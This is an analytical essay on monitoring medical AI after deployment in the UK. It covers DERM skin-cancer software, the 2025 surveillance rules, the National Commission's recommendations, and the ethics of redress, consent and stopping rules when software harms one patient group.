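Even the last row may be optimistic for people with dark skin. In the 2023 study, the 94 lesions from patients with the two darkest skin types included one confirmed basal cell carcinoma and no melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas. One case is far too few for a reliable rate, but if that rate held, the services would have to assess about 1.3 million lesions to find 150 cancers in this group. That is more than two years of all the country's urgent skin referrals at the 2019–20 level.

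False alarms are easier to monitor than missed cancers because benign lesions are common. The 88 benign lesions from those patients were enough to suggest that DERM cleared too few of them, but the same data provided almost no evidence about whether it missed their cancers.

Measuring sensitivity takes even longer because the cancers DERM misses are diagnosed last. Suppose a service sees 25 cancers a month, or 150 in six months, and DERM's sensitivity has fallen to 90 per cent. DERM refers 135 of the 150 patients, and if biopsy results take two months, they confirm these cancers by month eight. The other 15 patients go home. If each returns a year after the first visit, the last of their biopsy results arrives in month 20. In month eight, the records therefore contain 135 cancers and no misses, so DERM's sensitivity appears to be 100 per cent. Version A of DERM was in use for about ten months,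 so a version could be out of use before anyone could calculate its sensitivity properly.

A second reader shortens the wait by finding some missed cancers within days. Checking only a sample costs less but finds far fewer of them. If the reviewers had looked at one in ten of the patients whom version A marked for discharge, they would probably have found about one of the 12 cancers.

### Surveillance rules since June 2025

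Great Britain kept its own version of older European device law after leaving the European Union, while Northern Ireland follows the EU device regulation. Great Britain's new surveillance rules, the Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024, took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply to devices that go on the market or into service from that date, whether they carry the British UKCA marking or the European CE marking.

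The UK's monitoring rules are close to the European ones, including on surveillance plans, trends and corrective actions. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) within the same time limits of 2, 10 or 15 days.

In 2023, Thomas and colleagues complained that surveillance duties were vague and that manufacturers revealed little about how they met them. The 2025 rules partly address this by giving manufacturers a clearer timetable, but manufacturers still choose most of the measures themselves, and the law does not require them to publish the results. A class IIa product like DERM needs a periodic safety report every two years. DERM's version A lasted less than half that long, so a report could arrive after hospitals had stopped using the version it described.

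The duties in these regulations fall on manufacturers. A separate clinical safety standard, DCB0160, requires NHS hospitals to assess the hazards of health software before they use it and to keep that assessment up to date. The assessment covers risks to patients in a particular hospital, which the manufacturer may not know about. But the standard doesn't require hospitals to measure sensitivity or send outcomes to the manufacturer, so manufacturers still depend on agreements like the ones Skin Analytics made with its two trusts.

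Medical device law does not cover some NHS software. The MHRA has confirmed that products intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to check are not medical devices under the current rules. If one of these products regularly left out patients' allergies, the surveillance regulations would not require its manufacturer to report the problem.

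### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Its chair was Alastair Denniston, a hospital consultant, and its deputy chair was Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and that 73 per cent of respondents thought the existing framework was not enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure does not measure public opinion. The commission also gathered evidence from polling and from workshops in which 78 members of the public discussed the subject in depth.

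The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the central recommendation on monitoring is that AI devices should be checked continuously in real use throughout their working lives. The commission wants manufacturers to report on performance more regularly and to have a clear way of telling the regulator when performance declines. It also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report suspected harm to the MHRA.

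More regular reports would help most if they combined data from several services. In the sample-size example, ten services together can find in six months a fault that would take one service five years. The commission treats fairness between groups of patients as part of safety, but a hospital acting alone will rarely see enough cancers to check this.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* summarises the commission's proposals for hospitals. Contracts would state which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital controls, so that front-line staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Health departments would produce tools for hospitals to judge whether they are ready for a particular product, and hospitals would share what they learn.

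A contract could oblige a hospital to return diagnoses within a fixed time, which would settle a practical problem in much of European and American surveillance. It could also name the person who may suspend the software. But if a large manufacturer writes the contract, its standard terms could make a small hospital responsible for most of the monitoring when the hospital has no staff to do it.

The commission also found that manufacturers themselves declare many AI products to be class I, so the regulator knows little about their risks and benefits. It thinks some of these products need more than registration before use. DERM was a self-declared class I product for most of the period covered by the 2023 study.

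Patients told the commission that they want to know when AI is involved in their care, and the commission recommends informing them in a "proportionate" way. It also recommends a public search tool for safety information about individual devices, including adverse incidents. At the two DERM services, patients gave informed consent to an assessment by the software, which callers in Copenhagen were not offered the chance to do. It is not yet settled what "proportionate" will require elsewhere. A notice on a waiting-room wall might count, but it would be of little help to a patient who wants to know whether a doctor looked at the photograph.

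To avoid the weakness of the American database, the public search tool would have to show both the number of reports about each device and the number of patients it had assessed.

### Conditional authorisation in law

The commission's most novel proposal is staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. The MHRA would let hospitals use a promising model early, under close supervision and tight limits, and would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe and effective in real use. HTN adds that the first hospitals would have to show they were ready for AI.

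Lawyers would call the first stage a conditional authorisation, a permission that the regulator can end if the holder does not meet stated duties. Under British medicines law, the MHRA can already grant one for a drug that meets a serious unmet need. It approves the drug on incomplete evidence, for a year at a time, if the company agrees to finish its studies. The next section takes up the moral question of whether it is fair to patients to gather evidence in this way.

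Devices are harder to fit into this scheme because the manufacturer or an approved body, not the MHRA, usually decides whether they may be sold. A staged route would therefore need rules on who grants the first permission, who receives the data, and what happens to patients and clinics if the permission ends. NICE's three-year recommendation for DERM has a similar purpose but lacks this legal force.

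The conditions would need numerical thresholds. For software like DERM, the first stage might allow use at five hospitals, with a second reader checking every discharge, until 150 cancers had been confirmed. The regulator could then stop requiring the second reader if the software had missed fewer than 13 of them. This condition is workable for patients as a whole, but a similar one for patients with dark skin might take decades to meet at five hospitals. The regulator would have to keep the second reader for those patients, accept a weaker test, or let the permission lapse for everyone. The announcement of the recommendations does not cover this choice, which regulators are likely to face with most diagnostic AI.

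Updates would complicate the stages further. If the manufacturer replaced the model after 100 cancers had been counted, the regulator would have to decide whether to restart the count. The commission wants a way to authorise planned changes in advance, much as American change control plans do. But a plan that kept the old count would need good evidence that the new version was at least as safe.

### What the government accepted

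On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives dates for some of the work but is less specific about other parts.

| Subject | Position after 6 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Managing changes to AI devices after release | Draft guidance promised by December 2026 |
| Which software counts as a device, and in which class | Consultation to begin in 2027 |
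| Timetable and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations | Roadmap promised by spring 2027 |
| AI Airlock, where companies test products with the regulator | Three more years of government funding |
| Staged authorisation | To be explored |
| Redress for patients who receive poor care | Government to work with health bodies, no date announced |

The third phase of the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox, focuses on post-market surveillance. The MHRA planned to choose the first companies in November 2026. The results should help the agency write guidance, but companies volunteer to take part, and a manufacturer with poor monitoring has little reason to apply.

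The MHRA writes its own guidance, so it can change it fairly quickly. Staged authorisation, new risk classes and fines for manufacturers would probably need new regulations, which ministers must put before Parliament. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, said laws change at "the speed of parliament, which is necessarily rigorous but not fast", according to Digital Health's *Overarching AI regulation expected by mid 2026, says MHRA chief*. Until any such regulations take effect, a manufacturer has to follow the 2025 surveillance regulations and can treat most of the commission's ideas as advice.

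### Enforcement and cost

Hugh Harvey, a doctor who writes about the regulation of medical AI, thinks conditional authorisation and monitoring could help both patients and developers, but only if somebody enforces and pays for the monitoring. Harvey (2026) points out in *Sharp focus* that a model's performance can decline for months without anyone noticing. This is consistent with the sample-size example, in which even a busy service with good records could need well over a year to detect a decline.

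The commission recommends stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including financial penalties. Fines work well against companies that fail to file reports on time, but are less useful when a company files every report and measures the wrong thing, because the MHRA would first have to show that the company's monitoring plan was inadequate. The trade association techUK has asked the MHRA to define what it expects, including how manufacturers should monitor drift and improper use and what should trigger further action. This would give companies certainty and the MHRA a standard it could enforce.

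Money is the more immediate difficulty. In March 2025 the government had already accepted 15 recommendations on AI devices from the Regulatory Horizons Council, an advisory body. One was to strengthen the capacity of the regulator, the MHRA, but HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) reports that the agency was to do this "within existing resources". The government accepted long-term funding for the agency only in principle, according to UKAuthority's *DHSC accepts proposals on regulation of AI in medical devices*. The Airlock did get money, beginning with £1 million for its pilot, but a sandbox handles a small number of products, while the duty to monitor would cover every AI device in use.

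Monitoring also creates work for hospitals. Staff have to match each DERM assessment with a biopsy result that may be in a different computer system, track down missing results, and look for patients who have come back. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI at the scale needed. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI for NHS hospitals, said that performance can change once a system is in routine use. The company would benefit from a duty to monitor, but the observation agrees with what independent researchers found in American hospitals.

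The benefits and burdens of using DERM may also fall on different people. Each patient DERM clears saves a dermatologist's appointment immediately, but checking for missed cancers continues for a year or more afterwards. A hospital short of money will be tempted to take the saving and postpone the checking, and neither the 2025 regulations nor the promised guidance on software changes would clearly prevent this.

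## Moral questions that arise once a system is in use

Hospitals can come to rely on software long before anyone knows how many cases it misses. In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, which became known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Ethical review after deployment can therefore draw on better evidence than certification before sale, but the system is harder to change by then.

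*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, keeping alternatives available, and continuing to question established technologies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the tension between knowledge and control is worse for some risks than for others. The AI cases fit this, since OpenAI reversed its sycophantic update far more quickly than hospitals replaced Epic's first sepsis model.

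Reviewing a system in use differs morally from certifying it before sale in five ways. Some of these differences are matters of principle and would remain however good the rules were. Others are practical, and better laws or stronger powers for reviewers could remove them.

### People already affected

Certifiers try to protect people from harm before a product is sold, but someone reviewing a system already in use may find that it has harmed people, and then has to ask what its owner owes them.

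When an AI system causes harm, the usual responses are to switch it off, reverse its decisions and pay compensation. Wong and Rieder (2025), in *After Harm*, argue that these can fall short. In their example, British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had adjusted in 2020, but students in Bangladesh who had taken the exams still felt deeply wronged, and their teachers resented being blamed for a system they had no say in. Drawing on the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, Wong and Rieder call for "moral repair", in which those responsible admit what they did, apologise, reaffirm the standards they broke and try to restore trust. If nobody can establish who was responsible, they argue, the wider community should at least acknowledge the harm.

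A health system that used the American care-programme score could recalculate old scores with a better target, find the patients it passed over and offer them places in the programme now. This would not be enough for patients whose illness had grown worse in the meantime.

It is harder to say what an owner owes when the system works as certified. Software with a sensitivity of 95 per cent misses one cancer in 20, and the patients whose cancers it misses are harmed but not necessarily wronged. Apologising to them for breaking a standard would make little sense, but money might still help. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, points out that New Zealand and the Nordic countries have schemes that compensate patients even if nobody is liable. Under such a scheme, patients would not have to prove that software whose workings are secret was defective.

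People can claim redress only if they know something went wrong. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects a general duty to tell patients about AI and warns that mandatory disclosure could help institutions avoid accountability for harm. A hospital might, for example, answer a complaint by pointing to a form that mentioned the software. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues for disclosure because patients who know that AI contributed to a finding can seek a second opinion and report errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* cites research showing that most patients favour disclosure, but clinicians in its own focus groups were much less keen and worried about the extra paperwork.

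Hatherley's argument is much weaker once a hospital has discovered a fault. Patients cleared by the faulty software need to know, because they may need another examination. Redress and this kind of warning make review during use different in principle from certification before sale, since nobody can owe redress before there is harm or a warning before there is a fault. Telling patients that a hospital uses AI at all is a difference in practice, and the hospital can do it from the first day.

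### Stopping also needs a reason

If nobody acts before an AI system is released, people carry on as they did before, but once it is in use, it keeps running unless someone makes the case for stopping it. In principle this difference shouldn't matter much, because releasing a system and keeping it in use both depend on how it compares with the best available alternative. That alternative may, however, have become worse while the system was in use.

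*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found one study with direct evidence that clinicians can lose skill through using AI. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who looked for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before AI became routine and 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures in the three months after. If lost skill explains the fall, a centre that switched the AI off would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than it did before it had the software. The season or the mix of patients might also explain the fall, because the study only compared two periods.

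A claim that stopping a system would do harm still needs evidence. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes software in Arkansas that cut the hours of home care for many disabled people. One of those people asked the state to turn it off and go back to human assessment. State officials resisted, and the state abandoned the software only three years later, after a court ruled against it. Human assessment had been available all along, and the delay probably did more harm than stopping would have.

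Most of this difference is practical, and an owner can reduce it by keeping a fallback. For instance, doctors could do some of their colonoscopies without AI. But part of the difference is a matter of principle, because a company that invites people to depend on a product, as with GPT-4o, takes on some duty not to withdraw it carelessly.

### Learning from people who did not agree

Some effects of a system appear only when people use it, so somebody has to be exposed to the system before anyone can learn what those effects are. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, therefore treats the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. A technology is experimental as long as there is too little experience of its use to judge its benefits and risks.

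Medical researchers ask each participant for informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this often cannot work for technology, because it may be impossible to identify everyone affected, any one of them could veto a technology however much it benefits others, and the information they need may not exist yet. Instead, he derives 16 conditions from the principles behind medical research codes. The table applies them to Amsterdam's 2023 pilot of its welfare model (author's own assessment).

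| Principle | Condition | Amsterdam's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits | Doubtful: the city could have run the model without acting on its flags |
| | Monitoring, with privacy protected | Monitoring met; privacy disputed |
| | Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Met |
| | Risks contained as far as reasonable | Largely met: staff checked each flag |
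| | Gradual scaling up | Met: nearly 1,600 applications |
| | Flexible, with no lock-in | Met: caseworkers could take over again |
| | No damage to resilience | Probably met, given the short trial |
| Doing good | Reasonable to expect social benefits | Disputed |
| Responsibility | Clear duties, including for stopping | Largely met: an alderman ended it |
| Autonomy | People are informed | Unclear for individual applicants |
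| | Approval by democratic bodies | Weak: officials informed councillors but did not ask them |
| | People can influence the experiment | Partly: clients changed the inputs but could not stop the pilot |
| | People can withdraw | Doubtful: someone who needs welfare cannot apply elsewhere |
| Justice | Vulnerable people are left out, protected or benefit particularly | Doubtful: welfare applicants are vulnerable as a group |
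| | Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Doubtful: wrongful flags fell unevenly |
| | Harm is reversible or compensated | Unclear for people whose payments were delayed |

The pilot does well on the conditions that limit harm and badly on those that give people a say. Van de Poel doesn't intend the conditions as a checklist, and a strong reason can override any of them, so counting how many the pilot meets would not settle whether it was acceptable. But the doubt about the first condition is serious, because it leaves little reason to expose applicants to the pilot without their agreement.

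Some philosophers doubt that "experiment" is the right word. The overview *Experiments, Ethics, and New Technologies* reports that Hansson separates experiments from observation, and that Kroes thinks "control" loses its usual scientific meaning once a technology is part of society. The objection matters morally because Copenhagen's trial could at least measure what the alerts did, whereas permanent use without a comparison exposes callers to the same software and people may learn nothing from it.

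Using an AI system can distort the evidence needed to update it. A hospital that wants to update a prediction tool needs to know how patients fare without it, but the tool has already changed their treatment. The hospital can withhold the tool from some patients, which is hard to justify if it has become standard care, or rely on statistical corrections whose assumptions may be wrong.

Lack of consent is mostly a practical difference, because people can usually be asked, as were the patients who agreed to an assessment by DERM. It becomes a difference in principle when nobody could reasonably ask for consent, for example when a caller's husband has just collapsed.

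### Access, money and reputation

A certifier can refuse the certificate until the manufacturer hands over a file, but a voluntary reviewer has no such leverage. Solaiman notes that manufacturers can use intellectual property law to refuse an inspection of their algorithms. He also notes that the EU's highest court has said courts may have to weigh trade secrets against a person's right to meaningful information about an automated decision. That right helps someone who challenges one decision, but a reviewer looking for a pattern needs records about many people.

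Publicity can partly make up for a reviewer's lack of legal power. *RISED* (2026), a proposal for testing medical AI before use, notes that vendors corrected commercial AI systems after Raji and Buolamwini published figures on their bias. Publicity works only if outsiders can test the product and the vendor cares about its reputation. The reviewer's dependence on voluntary access is a practical difference from certification before sale, because a law could make access a condition of keeping a system in use.

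Owners also have reasons to defend a system they have paid for and praised in public. Collingridge similarly warned that experts who depend on an established technology can become dogmatic about it. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and found that some owners ignored or discredited their critics. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems, mostly after release, but the team chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so this figure doesn't measure how often such campaigns succeed.

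An organisation may also withdraw a system that deserves to continue because of money. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, found that organisations often abandon AI for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as cost, missing skills or a change of priorities. They point out that this can deprive people of a well-designed system with real benefits. Reviewers should therefore be as sceptical when an organisation finds it convenient to withdraw a system as when it insists on keeping one.

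A conflict of interest exists before certification too, since a manufacturer has usually spent a lot by then, but it is stronger after release, when the deployer has also spent money and made public promises. The cost of replacing a system is a legitimate reason to keep using it, but money already spent is not, and owners can easily present past spending as a replacement cost.

### Whether later review excuses weak testing

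Some researchers worry that the promise of later checks will make everyone less careful at the start. *RISED* calls for tests before use that end in a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, so that a respectable overall score cannot hide a missed threshold. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, published a related warning that, with occasional audits, patients are already suffering harm by the time a tool is broken enough for anyone to notice. It proposes steady maintenance, but its point about timing also supports better testing beforehand.

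Others think testing before use is overrated. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Ethical AI in radiology*, van Leeuwen told a radiology congress that monitoring in clinical practice should be the real standard, because scanners, software and patients all change. Solaiman cites Ho, who argues that one-off approval keeps patients from getting later improvements and that AI cannot advance through tightly controlled trials alone.

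The cases support certification before sale for some faults and review during use for others. The racial bias of the care-programme score was detectable before release, so it would have been unreasonable for its manufacturer to leave it to later review. The weak response of Copenhagen's dispatchers appeared only once they worked with the software. A fair rule would require manufacturers to check before release for any fault that existing records or a modest trial could reveal, and to monitor for other faults once the system is in use.

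Later review is also weakest for small groups. In the DERM calculation, a single clinic could need decades to notice a fall in sensitivity for such a group. A test before sale would need just as many cancer cases, but the manufacturer could collect past cases from many hospitals without sending anyone home undiagnosed. Strict testing for small groups may delay a product, but monitoring cannot replace that testing within a useful time.

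### Limits fixed in advance

A middle position between these two is for an authority to approve a system together with a limit on acceptable harm, a rule for when to stop using it, and a named person with the power to suspend it. All three would be in place before the system is used on the first patient. Setting the limit early has an advantage over setting it later, because a hospital that already depends on the software will be tempted to choose a lenient one.

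*Bounding the Black Box* gives the idea a statistical form. The authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs the system may receive. A later test against the same limits determines whether the certificate still holds. Aviation already sets such a limit for critical functions such as flight control, which may fail no more than once in a billion hours. No major framework for AI sets a comparable figure. The proposed test only estimates how often small random changes to an input cause an error, so it would not detect an unfair target or staff who ignore alerts.

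For a skin-cancer clinic, the rule might be to suspend the software if it misses 13 of 150 confirmed cancers. The medical director could suspend it sooner after any serious unforeseen harm, and only a committee outside the department could restart it. The director needs this discretion because a numerical rule covers only harms that someone thought to count. A director who feared for their job might not use this power, so the approval should protect anyone who uses it in good faith.

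A rule can also be so strict that a false alarm deprives patients of a good system. Certification always implies an "acceptable" number of missed cancers. Some people will object to any such number, but publishing it at least lets patients dispute it.

Several proposals for governing AI over its whole life could contain such limits. Solaiman compares them:

- The World Health Organization's 2023 guidance runs from development to surveillance, but has no mechanism for patients to obtain redress.
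- Gerke and colleagues want regulators to assess the whole system around the software, including how staff use it and what training they need.
- Hassan and colleagues propose a governance committee that controls whether a project moves from one stage to the next.
- Cohen and colleagues would let patients appeal against important AI decisions, possibly to human experts.

Solaiman's "True Lifecycle Approach" covers research, approval and use, with patients' rights built into each stage. It combines elements from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had regulated different parts of the cycle. Solaiman helped write Qatar's guidelines and admits that others may reject the proposal. Of these ideas, the appeal would help a patient who doubts a diagnosis the most. It could not reveal a pattern across thousands of patients, but a committee with a stopping rule could.

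### When to suspend a system that harms one group

The hardest case for a stopping rule is a system that helps most people and harms a minority. Suppose a hospital uses software to detect internal bleeding in 10,000 patients a year, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. Without the software, 20 patients per 1,000 in each group suffer serious harm from a late diagnosis. With it, the rate falls to 14 in group A but rises to 30 in group B, because the software often misses bleeding in group B and doctors wrongly believe those patients are fine.

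| Decision | Harmed in group A | Harmed in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it for everyone | 126 | 30 | 156 |
| Suspend it for everyone | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Suspend it for group B only | 126 | 20 | 146 |

Suspending the software for group B alone is best for both groups. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) defends this choice for some products, including a breast cancer tool that its Cambridge developers built only for women because they had too little data on men. The paper proposes telling excluded patients why they are excluded, giving them better access to human specialists, and urgently collecting the missing data. Vandersluis also works for the AI arm of the drug company GSK.

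If the hospital cannot tell the groups apart, it has to choose between the first two rows. The total favours keeping the software, but group B may already be worse off in other ways. Vandersluis and Savulescu appeal to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that benefits to worse-off people count for more, though not without limit. Let *w* be the weight of one harm in group B compared with one in group A. Suspension prevents 10 harms in group B and causes 54 in group A, so it is better only if

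10*w* > 54, or *w* > 5.4

Now suppose doctors have lost some skill, so that without the software 22 patients per 1,000 would suffer harm. Suspension would then prevent only 8 harms in group B and cause 72 in group A, so *w* would have to exceed 9 to justify it. It can therefore be right to keep using software that should not have been released. If *w* is 7, a certifier should refuse the software, but a later reviewer should leave it running, at least until doctors have regained their skill.

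Vandersluis and Savulescu would disagree with part of this reasoning. They reject harming a minority to help others, and they favour delay if developers cannot separate the groups. Delay is easier to defend before release, when group A goes without a benefit it has never had. Once the system is running, applying the same principle would take away protection that patients in group A already have.

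The calculation also treats uncertain figures as known. If the hospital had compared 1,000 patients from group B before the software with 1,000 after, a difference as large as that between 20 and 30 would appear by chance about 15 times in 100 even if the software had no effect (author's own calculation). While the hospital waits for stronger evidence, group B bears the risk. The stopping rule should therefore set in advance how much evidence of harm is enough. For a serious harm, the hospital might suspend the software for group B on weaker evidence than it would need to suspend it for everyone.

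The totals also leave out what the hospital owes to patients the software has already harmed, and whether anyone in group B agreed to the risk. Calculating them takes the groups as given. *Generalization* warns that excluding people by social category, without a biological reason, could spread the injustice that left them out of the data.

An exclusion meant to be temporary can also last. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede that a manufacturer may neglect the smaller group once it can sell to the larger one, and they want regulators to check that the manufacturer carries out its plan to include everyone. The original approval could set a deadline for this. The penalty for missing it should be a fine, because withdrawing the software from the larger group would deprive those patients of it over a delay that was the manufacturer's fault.
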